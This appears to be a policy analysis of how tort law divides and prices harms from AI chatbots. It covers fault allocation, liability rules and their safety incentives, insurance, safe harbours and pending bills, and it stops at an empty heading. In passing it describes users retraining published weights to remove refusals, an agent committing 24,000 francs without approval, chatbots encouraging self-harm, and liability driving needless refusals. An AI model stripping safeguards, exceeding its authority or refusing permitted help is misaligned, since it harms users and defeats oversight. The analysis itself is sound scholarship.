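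These agreements don't bind the injured person, who can sue either company. They determine which company bears the loss afterwards, and they protect a company only to the extent that the other can pay. A large developer may require every startup that uses its model to indemnify it, but the clause does little good if a single judgment would bankrupt the startup. Without a contract, a defendant that has paid more than its share can usually sue the others for contribution, but they may also be unable to pay.

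### When anyone can change the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't see the conversations, correct the model or ban anyone.

This weakens a product claim, because a defect normally has to exist when the product leaves its maker. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine and a worker was hurt. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the injury because its customer had destroyed the safety feature. The same court limited the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), in which a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder. It held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about removing a guard. Many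 other states ask whether the maker could have foreseen the change, and the removal of safeguards from a published model is easy to foresee.

Judge Conway's remark about publicly available technology also helps developers who publish weights, but less than it seems to. She was discussing a startup that might have built something similar to Google's technology, whereas a startup that downloads published weights uses the developer's actual model. A court could treat publishing the weights as supplying a component. The developer would still have a strong answer to the claim that it took part in designing the app, since it may not have known the app existed.

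Hilbert would let adequate warnings shift responsibility from the developer to whoever deploys or uses the model, so that liability does not stifle open models. This is sensible between two companies but does little for a stranger whom a user harms with an altered copy, because the stranger never saw a warning and may not be able to find the person who altered the model. The stranger could still sue the developer for negligence in releasing the model, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done first, such as testing how easily users could remove the safeguards. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive's exemption for free software does not protect a company that builds such software into a commercial product.

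### Sharing the loss

Jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault. Comparative fault reduces the plaintiff's award by their own percentage. California applies this rule without a limit, so a plaintiff who was 90 per cent at fault can still recover 10 per cent of the damages. Most states set a limit. Some bar recovery if the plaintiff's share is 50 per cent or more, and others, including Florida since 2023, only if it is more than 50 per cent. A few, such as Maryland and North Carolina, still bar a negligence claim if the plaintiff was at fault at all.

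States also differ on what happens when one defendant can't pay. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any defendant, and will collect it from one that has money.

Suppose a user suffers a $10 million loss. The jury finds the user 40 per cent at fault, the deployer 25 per cent and the developer 35 per cent. The deployer is insolvent.

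| Rule | Developer pays | User bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $3.5 million | $6.5 million |
| California's split, if $2 million of the loss is economic | $4 million | $6 million |
| Deployer's share divided in proportion to fault | $4.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Joint and several | $6 million | $4 million |

California's split comes from a 1986 ballot measure. Defendants are jointly liable for economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of non-economic damages, such as pain or the loss of a child's companionship. In the example, the developer owes 60 per cent of the $2 million and 35 per cent of the remaining $8 million, a total of $4 million. If $6 million of the loss were economic, because the user needed lifelong care, the developer would owe $5 million. Companies therefore benefit most from the split when a teenager dies, since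 the economic loss is then usually small. But in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in the chain that made and sold a single defective product remain jointly liable for all the damages. Calling a chatbot a product could raise this developer's bill from $4 million to $6 million.

The third rule divides the missing share among the remaining parties, including the plaintiff, so the developer's 35 per cent becomes 35 parts out of 75, or about 47 per cent. Several states do this by statute.

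If the jury instead finds the user 55 per cent at fault, the user recovers nothing in Florida but could still recover up to $4.5 million in California.

So the division of loss depends heavily on whether a suicidal user is at fault. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a New Jersey court held that a hospital could not blame a patient for harming herself, because its duty of care included preventing self-harm. Under that rule, OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would count for little. But a court might not extend the rule to a chatbot company, which has not taken custody of anyone. Jurors also judge a child's care by the standard of a child of the same age.

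### When the user attacks someone else

When a user shoots someone, the victim usually bears no fault, but a jury may still put nearly all of the fault on the user, leaving little for the developer or deployer. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man was attacked in a California bar's car park. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the victim, so the bar owed only 20 per cent of the damages for pain.

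If California law governs the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI could benefit greatly from this rule. If a family's loss is $10 million, of which $1 million is economic, and the jury finds the shooter 90 per cent at fault, OpenAI would pay $1.9 million. The victims' aiding-and-abetting claim could let them avoid the rule, because California's Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that defendants who commit intentional torts can't use it.

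Florida's courts take the opposite approach. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man in a Walmart car park, and the state's Supreme Court refused to let the careless defendants reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. A 2023 law changed this for owners of commercial property, but OpenAI is not being sued as a property owner in the Florida State University case. If the widow in that case wins, she may therefore be able to recover her whole loss from OpenAI, however much the gunman was to blame.

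### What jurors do with the model's share

A model can't be a defendant, so none of these percentages can be assigned to it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people reassign the blame they would have given to an AI system. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four written cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a third round, participants learned how the law turns percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

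Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the system in at least one, making 97 such allocations. When they divided the blame again without the system as an option, the deployer did not take on the system's full share in 71 of the 97, and some of it went to the victim, the user or both. One participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the system 15. Without the system, the same participant gave the victim 25 per cent, the deployer 30 and the user 45, so the deployer's share fell.

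The figure of 71 overstates the problem. Many of these participants had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which is defensible if nobody has told them that a company is responsible for its software. Only 26 of 95 allocations (27 per cent) gave the victim or the user more than proportional scaling would have. Two of the four cases described a deployer that had not contributed to the harm, so some participants may have been right not to blame it.

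Nguyen and colleagues also expected people to adjust their percentages once they knew about the cut-offs, but only 10 of 258 allocations crossed a threshold after the participant had learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not. One person lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent but gave the same reasons. Another raised the deployer's from 10 to 51, relying on an assurance about data safety that the case never mentioned. All four rules together moved results towards the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin from 0.3 to 7.6. Real juries may adjust more. The study cites Best and Donohue's 2012 comparison of verdicts, in which juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where doing so ended the claim.

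The participants read short summaries, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and did not deliberate. None of the cases involved a suicide or a shooting. The deployer was also the only company involved, so the study can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a startup.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. In the worked example, the developer would then have to cover the $2.5 million that the deployer does not pay. Joint and several liability would not help when blame shifts from the machine to the victim. This happened in 23 of the 97 allocations, with no increase in the user's share. A clear jury instruction that the company is responsible for what its model does might help more. Jurors may blame the AI on their own, even where AB 316 keeps defendants from doing so.

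### Hilbert's layers

None of these rules gives a jury a method for reaching 25 or 35 per cent. Hilbert traces every output back to human decisions and would sort those decisions into five stages, from choosing the objective to the user's prompts and later monitoring. At each stage, a court would ask whether the party's decision was deliberate, whether it contributed to a foreseeable harm, and what share of the blame it deserves. Hilbert compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides, which the developer weights without choosing how a particular roll lands.

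The stages help sort evidence between companies. Hilbert gives the example of a chatbot that misses the connection between a message about a school shooting and later questions about a particular school. If the deployer cut the memory between messages, the blame moves from the developer to the deployer.

The method works less well between a company and an injured user. Hilbert's grading by specific intent counts against a suicidal user, whose intention is usually more specific than anyone's at the company. Taken literally, it would put most of the loss on the victims the safeguards were meant to protect. Foreseeability would shift more of the loss to the company, but Hilbert gives no rule for weighing it against intent.

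Hilbert admits that each company's share is hard to prove, and points to the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, which makes a polluter prove that its share is limited. That law is harsher than Hilbert describes, because a polluter that fails to prove its share can owe the whole cost. Under that rule, the developer in the example would owe $6 million unless it could show which part of the harm came from the deployer's app.

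### Yao's interactions

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, looks at the relationship between the user and the system instead. The framework is for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering. Yao sorts each harmful step into one of three types:

- In tool use, the person controls every step, and ordinary product law applies.
- In collaborative planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps.
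- In autonomous drift, the system pursues something the user never asked for.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao calls this collaborative planning, because the payment was a means to his goal. The man had not approved it, so the company that let the agent make such commitments without asking may be liable. If he had knowingly given the agent power to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

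Yao treats a companion chatbot that begins encouraging self-harm unprompted as drift, and compares it to an employee who abandons the job for private business. The employer is then no longer liable for what the employee does. Yao puts the user, who bears no fault, in the employer's place and holds the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The comparison only explains why the user should not pay. The developer's liability has to rest on product law, and a court may still decide that a chatbot is not a product.

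Sorting a case into one of the categories depends on whether the log contains a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harm. That is fairly easy to check when an agent has booked or bought something, but a conversation may have no stated goal and no separate steps. The Raine family could describe the harmful replies as drift, while OpenAI could point to messages in which Adam raised the subject of suicide himself. Yao would count missing or selective logs against the company responsible for keeping them, which is a sound rule even if one rejects the categories.

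In the worked example, a finding of drift would reduce the user's 40 per cent share to zero and leave the companies liable for the full $10 million. Yao often names the developer and the deployer together and offers no method for dividing the loss between them. Hilbert's stages are better suited to dividing it. Yao also leaves open what should happen when the liable company can't pay, and suggests that compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would handle this better than dividing fault more finely.

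## Which liability rule would lead companies to invest in the right amount of safety?

A rule for dividing losses also affects how much companies will spend to prevent them. Economists usually analyse that effect with a model from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The cost to society is

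*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

and the right amount of care is whatever makes this sum smallest. Past that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm, which is the comparison behind Learned Hand's formula. Shavell left out legal costs, attitudes to risk and the fairness of who ends up paying, so the model can't show what victims deserve.

### One company under four rules

Suppose a company's chatbot would cause $50 million of expected harm a year if the company took no care. Medium care costs $10 million and reduces the expected harm to $20 million. High care costs $30 million and reduces it to $15 million. Medium care is best because high care would cost another $20 million and prevent only another $5 million of harm.

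The table shows what the company itself would pay under each rule, in millions of dollars. A company that looks only at its own costs picks the lowest figure in the column.

| Care | Expected harm | Cost to society | No liability | Liability for known wrongs only | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Medium | 20 | 30 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
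| High | 15 | 45 | 30 | 31.5 | 30 | 45 |

With no liability, safety is only an expense, so the company takes no care. Under strict liability, its costs equal society's, so it chooses medium care. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would call medium care reasonable. A company that took less would owe $50 million, while one that took medium care would pay only $10 million for that care. So the company would also choose medium care, but the people who suffer the remaining $20 million of harm would get no compensation.

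The column for known wrongs shows a simplified version of aiding-and-abetting liability. It assumes that staff know of one tenth of the harm, because they have read a tenth of the conversations that lead to it. Medium care would then cost $10 million and save the company only $3 million in damages, so the company would take no care. Medium care would be worthwhile under this rule only if staff knew of more than a third of the harm.

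### The decision to launch

A company also decides whether to offer a chatbot at all, and to how many people. Economists call this its activity level. Shavell's main result is that negligence and strict liability both lead to the right level of care but to different activity levels. In his driving example, careful drivers under negligence owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so they ignore that risk when deciding how far to drive, and they drive too much. Under strict liability they pay for every accident, so they make only the trips that are worth the risk.

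Suppose the chatbot would bring in $25 million a year. Under negligence, the company spends $10 million on medium care, makes $15 million and launches. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining $20 million of harm and lose $5 million, so it doesn't launch. If the $25 million is the chatbot's full value to its users, strict liability leads to the right decision, because the chatbot would cost society $30 million.

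Now suppose users also gain $40 million that the company can't charge them for. The chatbot is then worth $65 million, and strict liability stops a launch that would have left society $35 million better off. In this example, negligence is the better rule whenever the unpaid benefit exceeds $5 million. Such benefits could be large for chatbots, which many people use without paying. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations as profit. But a company can't assume that its product is like that, because a companion app that holds lonely people's attention for hours may be worth less to them than they pay for it.

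### Users and strangers

Shavell's results also depend on whether the victims are the company's customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. In the example, users who knew they would bear the remaining $20 million of harm would pay only $5 million for the chatbot. The company couldn't cover the cost of medium care, so it would stay out of the market even under negligence.

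Chatbot users are unlikely to know how risky each chatbot is. In Shavell's restaurant example, when diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen more carefully can't charge more, because diners can't tell it apart from the others. Similarly, a parent choosing between two chatbots can't see which one's safeguards fail more often after several hundred messages. This is a good reason not to leave safety to the market alone.

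Strict liability works in Shavell's model even when customers misjudge the risk, because the price includes the expected damages and customers know they will be compensated. He notes an exception for losses that money can't compensate for, such as death. Since deaths are the most serious harm in the chatbot suits, strict liability would not fully correct for a teenager's or parent's misjudgement of the danger.

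Users can also affect the risk, for example by how long they talk to a companion character. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the size of the loss can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. People defamed by a chatbot or attacked by one of its users can usually do nothing to protect themselves, so making the company pay doesn't discourage them from taking useful precautions. The economic case for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm to these strangers, though they currently have some of the weakest claims in tort law.

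Outside product law, American courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the activity shouldn't have to be uncommon, because common activities can cause just as much harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. Courts may accept the comparison for training the most advanced models, which few companies do, but chatting with an AI would be hard to describe as uncommon.

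### When courts can't judge care

The table assumes a court can tell medium care from no care. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can prevent a plaintiff from proving what the company did wrong, even when the company probably made a mistake. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this difficulty to developers, who disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to check their claims.

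In the example, a careless company faces the full $50 million only if every victim can prove carelessness. If one victim in ten can, it expects to pay $5 million, which is less than the cost of medium care. Negligence would give the company a financial reason to take medium care only if at least one victim in five could prove carelessness. *Law Proofing the Future* treats liability without proof of fault as a workable alternative for such cases.

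Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, but they would still have to decide whether its chatbot caused the harm. Going by OpenAI's figures, more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT, and some of them would die whatever it replied. If courts made the company pay for those deaths too, the amount it owed would depend partly on how many people in crisis it served, and it could reduce that amount by turning them away.

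### Harms that nobody traces

Some victims never sue because they never find out what happened. An employer may read a chatbot's false accusation about an applicant and reject the applicant without mentioning it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.

If victims trace only a quarter of the harm, a strictly liable company that takes no care expects to pay $12.5 million in damages. Medium care would cost it $10 million plus $5 million in damages, so it takes no care. Negligence works better here because a company that takes medium care isn't liable at all. The company therefore spends $10 million on care to avoid $12.5 million in expected damages. But if more than a fifth of the victims who sue fail to prove carelessness, the company goes back to taking no care.

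The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by the ratio of victims to plaintiffs, which is four in this case. American courts can do this only through punitive damages, and a company usually has not behaved badly enough to justify those just because its failures go unnoticed.

### Companies that can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why this weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a company faces a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 billion loss, and can halve that chance by spending $6 million. The expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But if the company has only $500 million of assets, that is the most it can lose, and its own expected loss falls only from $5 million to $2.5 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend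 the $6 million.

A company would need $1.2 billion of assets for this precaution to pay for itself under strict liability, but only $600 million under negligence, where taking the precaution removes its liability entirely. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money rather than effort, as most AI safety work does. Care is slightly cheaper for a poor company because the money it spends on care would otherwise go to victims if the company failed. In the example, this discount is worth only about $30,000 because the accident is so unlikely.

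In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered whether AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. He thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many startups could not, and OpenAI's survival would depend on whether its investors put in more money. His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion, and the largest startups have grown since. Trout concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and he thought the race for market share was at least as important a problem.

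That conclusion applies to companies that train the most advanced models, but a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model could be unable to pay the damages for a single death.

### When the benefits of safety go to someone else

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies the same AI system to several competing companies. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety and negotiates a fee with each customer, and the customers then add their own safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the customers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because its fees give it only part of the value of its safety work.

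Suppose a safer model would save three app makers $5 million each, and the developer can raise its fees by half of that. If the safety work costs $10 million, the developer would not do it, because it would collect only $7.5 million in extra fees, even though the work would save the app makers $15 million.

Making the developer liable might not correct underinvestment in safety. In Tsoy's main model only the customers pay for accidents, but an extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results. A legal minimum level of safety does raise spending, though a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which are closer to the harms in the chatbot suits than to catastrophes, but it assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful. If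 that is wrong, heavier liability could also lead to systems that refuse too much.

### The incentive not to look

A liability rule that depends on what a company knows can make it profitable not to know. Suppose the company in the example has taken medium care, and then finds that staff could review its most worrying conversations for $2 million a year and prevent $6 million of the remaining harm. The review is worth doing, but staff would then be aware of half of the $14 million of harm still left.

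If the company is liable only for wrongs it knows about, reviewing costs it $2 million plus $7 million in damages, while not reviewing costs it nothing, so it doesn't review. Under strict liability, it reviews, because reviewing costs $16 million in total and not reviewing costs $20 million. Under negligence, it also reviews, as long as courts treat a failure to review as careless.

In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the most damaging allegations against OpenAI concern what its reviewers concluded in June 2025. A company that never reviewed the account would have no such record to explain. It could still face a negligence claim for having no reviewers, but that claim is harder to win than one based on a reviewer's notes.

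The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because it doesn't cover a company that never set up a system that might raise a suspicion. A rule that also covers what a careful company would have found removes more of that incentive. Even under negligence, though, internal tests create documents that plaintiffs can later use, so lawyers may advise a company to test less or write less down.

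### Needless refusals and surveillance

Too much liability can also cause harm. Suppose a good answer to a medical question is worth $2 to the user, and one such answer in ten million leads to a $10 million injury. The expected harm is $1, so answering is worthwhile. But if the company earns ten cents from the exchange and is strictly liable, it expects to lose 90 cents and will refuse to answer. Under negligence, it could answer carefully and owe nothing.

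A user who gets a refusal loses the $2 but has no claim, since courts seldom hold anyone liable for declining to help. Companies therefore pay damages for dangerous answers but almost never for refusals. This may most hurt people in distress who get a hotline number instead of a conversation.

The same imbalance encourages surveillance. In the earlier example, each staff review of a conversation cost the company $5 and cost the user $20 in lost privacy. A company that must pay whenever a user hurts someone will weigh the damages it avoids against its own $5 cost. It will consider the user's $20 loss only if users notice the reviews and leave. Under a negligence rule, a jury can consider lost privacy when it decides what care was reasonable, but jurors who have just heard from a bereaved parent may give it little weight.

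### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could pay for

People worried about catastrophes proposed most of the remedies below, and some suit harmful conversations better than others. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that no company could compensate the victims and courts might not survive to order compensation. Ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking such a disaster. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in cases of smaller harm, so that companies pay in advance for the larger risks they took.

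Suppose releasing a model carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs $10 million, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million, which the company would otherwise ignore. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the company would expect to pay that $10 million and would have a reason to reduce the larger risk.

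*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post summarising Weil's proposal, identifies two obstacles in current law, which requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court added a constitutional limit in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), saying that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be valid. The award in the example is ten times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would cause a tenfold error in the award.

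Weil also concedes that companies might eliminate the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely. He would therefore set the award according to how closely the two risks are connected. If a chatbot helps a gunman because its safeguards are easy to get around, the same weakness might help someone plan a far deadlier attack, so an extra award makes some sense. If a companion character is too affectionate to a teenager, the harm is serious but has little to do with catastrophe, so Weil's proposal would add little or nothing to the damages.

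Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. He has a point about incentives, because a regulator has to know which precautions work, whereas a company facing liability can find out for itself. But this advantage disappears if nobody can prove causation or the company can't pay.

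### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could restore the missing incentive for the company with $500 million of assets. An insurer that covered the whole $2 billion loss would charge about $20 million a year if the company took no precautions, and about $10 million if it could see that the company had taken them. Spending $6 million on precautions would therefore save the company $10 million in premiums. A legislature would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a company that can't lose more than $500 million has no reason to buy $2 billion of cover.

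In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance improves incentives when insurers can observe care and weakens them when they can't. If the premium is $20 million whether or not the company takes the $6 million precaution, the company gains nothing by taking it. A company with $1.5 billion of assets would have taken the precaution without insurance, because it would have saved $7.5 million, but with full cover it would stop. Shavell also notes that the requirement can exclude companies with few assets from an activity. Care and the premium together cost $16 million, so a startup that earns less than that would close, even if it gave users large benefits they didn't pay for.

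Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writes that besides charging premiums, insurers can audit a company, refuse to cover it, pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But they have also sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He thinks insurers improve safety most for rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than customers. He classes an injury to a user who follows a chatbot's bad advice as a small, frequent accident, where he expects insurers to add little because market pressure already encourages some safety. That seems too optimistic for companion apps, whose users can't easily compare risks and whose makers may be unable to pay for the harm.

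Trout would require insurance only from a few major developers and only for catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, had proposed copying the American rule for nuclear power, under which the operator alone is liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. Victims then don't have to argue over how to divide the blame among companies. But if developers alone were liable, liability would give a deployer that removed a model's safeguards no reason to restore them, so the rule suits nuclear plants better than models that thousands of businesses adapt.

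Insurance is also hard to combine with Weil's punitive damages. California doesn't allow companies to insure against them, so a startup without assets could ignore the threat of having to pay them. Weil's current framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it for a talk he gave in February, includes strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. A legislature that adopted all three would have to decide whether to let companies insure against punitive damages.

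### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private organisations certify developers, who would then be protected from tort suits. Developers would know what they had to do, and the certifiers could judge technical work better than a jury.

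Whether this improves safety depends on the standard. If the certifier in the first example requires medium care, the company spends $10 million and society gets the best result, even if victims don't sue. If the certifier requires only a published safety document that costs $1 million, the company publishes the document and the harm stays at $50 million. Standards also go out of date. Under negligence, a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have adopted a precaution that appeared last month, but a certified company can wait until the certifier adds it to the standard. And if companies choose and pay their certifiers, the lenient ones will get more business.

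The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, separates audits from liability protection for developers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the June 2026 draft gave the liability shield to the organisations that carry out audits. The shield would encourage organisations to become auditors but remove one reason for them to be thorough, though they would still depend on a government licence. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as introduced on August 3, with no further progress.

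### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil liability for an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing its testing and limitations. It would also have to explain the system's known weaknesses to professionals. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

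Lummis's office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill is not "blanket immunity" and that professionals remain responsible for their advice. The economic case for the bill is that a doctor can often catch a wrong dose more easily than a developer can prevent every one. But the doctor can't retrain the model or see how often it fails, and a developer that was merely careless would pay nothing. The bill's definition of an error even includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm.

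The bill also gives developers an incentive to test less. A developer would lose its protection if it failed to update its documents within 30 days after it "discovers" an important new weakness, and the omission caused harm. A developer that ran fewer tests would discover fewer weaknesses. Replacing "discovers" with "discovers or should have discovered" would reduce this incentive.

The RISE Act would not affect most chatbot suits, because users such as Adam Raine, Sewell Setzer and the Florida pastor were not professionals serving clients. According to Steptoe, the bill had not advanced past introduction as of August 2026.

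### Illinois and the cap on large losses

A cap on damages has the same effect on incentives as a shortage of assets. If the law limited liability to $500 million, even the richest company would save only $2.5 million by taking the $6 million precaution in the earlier example.

Illinois considered going further with SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026. The bill would have removed a developer's liability for "critical harms" from a frontier model unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or accept certain European or federal commitments instead. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property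 damage.

Under this bill, taking the precaution would not have reduced the damages owed by the company in the example, as long as omitting it was merely careless. But a company that negligently injured one person would have remained liable, and even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have fallen well below the threshold for protection. The protection applied to the largest losses, where the incentive to take precautions is already weakest because companies may be unable to pay.

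OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the bill's liability shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and that experts said the bill set a very low bar. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state senate that the company did not support the liability provision and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (BillTrack50, 2026) and did not pass it.

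Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. It requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and have outside auditors check that they do. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 focuses on catastrophic risks, so its audits will probably not cover how a chatbot treats a suicidal user after several hundred messages.

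## Has liability made companies safer in practice?

In theory, liability makes a company more careful if the company can pay and courts can judge what it did. Researchers have tested this mostly on physical goods such as aircraft and medical devices. Apparently nobody has published a comparable study of chatbots, so the existing studies apply to chatbots only to the extent that chatbots resemble those goods.

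### Small aircraft

Annual sales of small American planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while manufacturers faced a growing number of suits, some over planes more than 20 years old. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most product liability claims against the maker of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examines whether accidents changed when planes turned eighteen, the age at which owners could no longer count on suing the manufacturer. Manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so any change at that age should reflect what owners and pilots did. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's blog post about the paper, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution,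 2013). Helland and Tabarrok attribute the drop to owners taking more care once they lost that protection, and they call the earlier behaviour moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost.

That is a large effect for people who were already risking their own lives. The study also can't show whether liability made the planes themselves safer, because manufacturers remained liable for every new plane's first eighteen years.

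Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, studied aircraft manufacturers, whose liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They say this cut sales of new planes by 90 per cent. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability was probably not the only reason sales fell, since the early 1980s also brought a recession and very high interest rates.

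Moral hazard applies poorly to the suicide suits, since a distressed teenager does not confide in ChatGPT more freely because his parents could sue OpenAI. It applies better to deployers, because a startup that expects the developer to pay for failures has less reason to add safeguards. Chatbots have no real counterpart to the ageing aircraft fleet, because a developer can replace a chatbot's model for every user overnight. They do have a counterpart to homebuilt planes, since a user whom ChatGPT refuses can download a model with published weights and run a copy without safeguards.

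### Medical implants

In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned a few cents from each implant. DuPont mostly won, but defending the suits cost far more than the business was worth. In the early 1990s DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

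*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Patent counts don't measure injuries, so the study can't show whether patients lost good implants or avoided bad ones.

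Of these industries, this one looks most like the market for language models. A developer may sell access to thousands of small apps, each of which brings in little money and could lead to a lawsuit. It might respond as DuPont did and stop supplying companion apps. But unlike DuPont, it can test how its model behaves in an app and cut off only the careless customers. Its model also writes the words the plaintiff complains about, so it has a weaker claim than DuPont to be treated as an innocent supplier.

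*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading medical device companies by Galasso and Luo, found that after lawsuits both the defendants and other companies selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies' patenting did not slow. If chatbot companies followed that pattern, the suits would lead to fewer new companion apps but about as much research on models as before.

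### Vaccines and research spending

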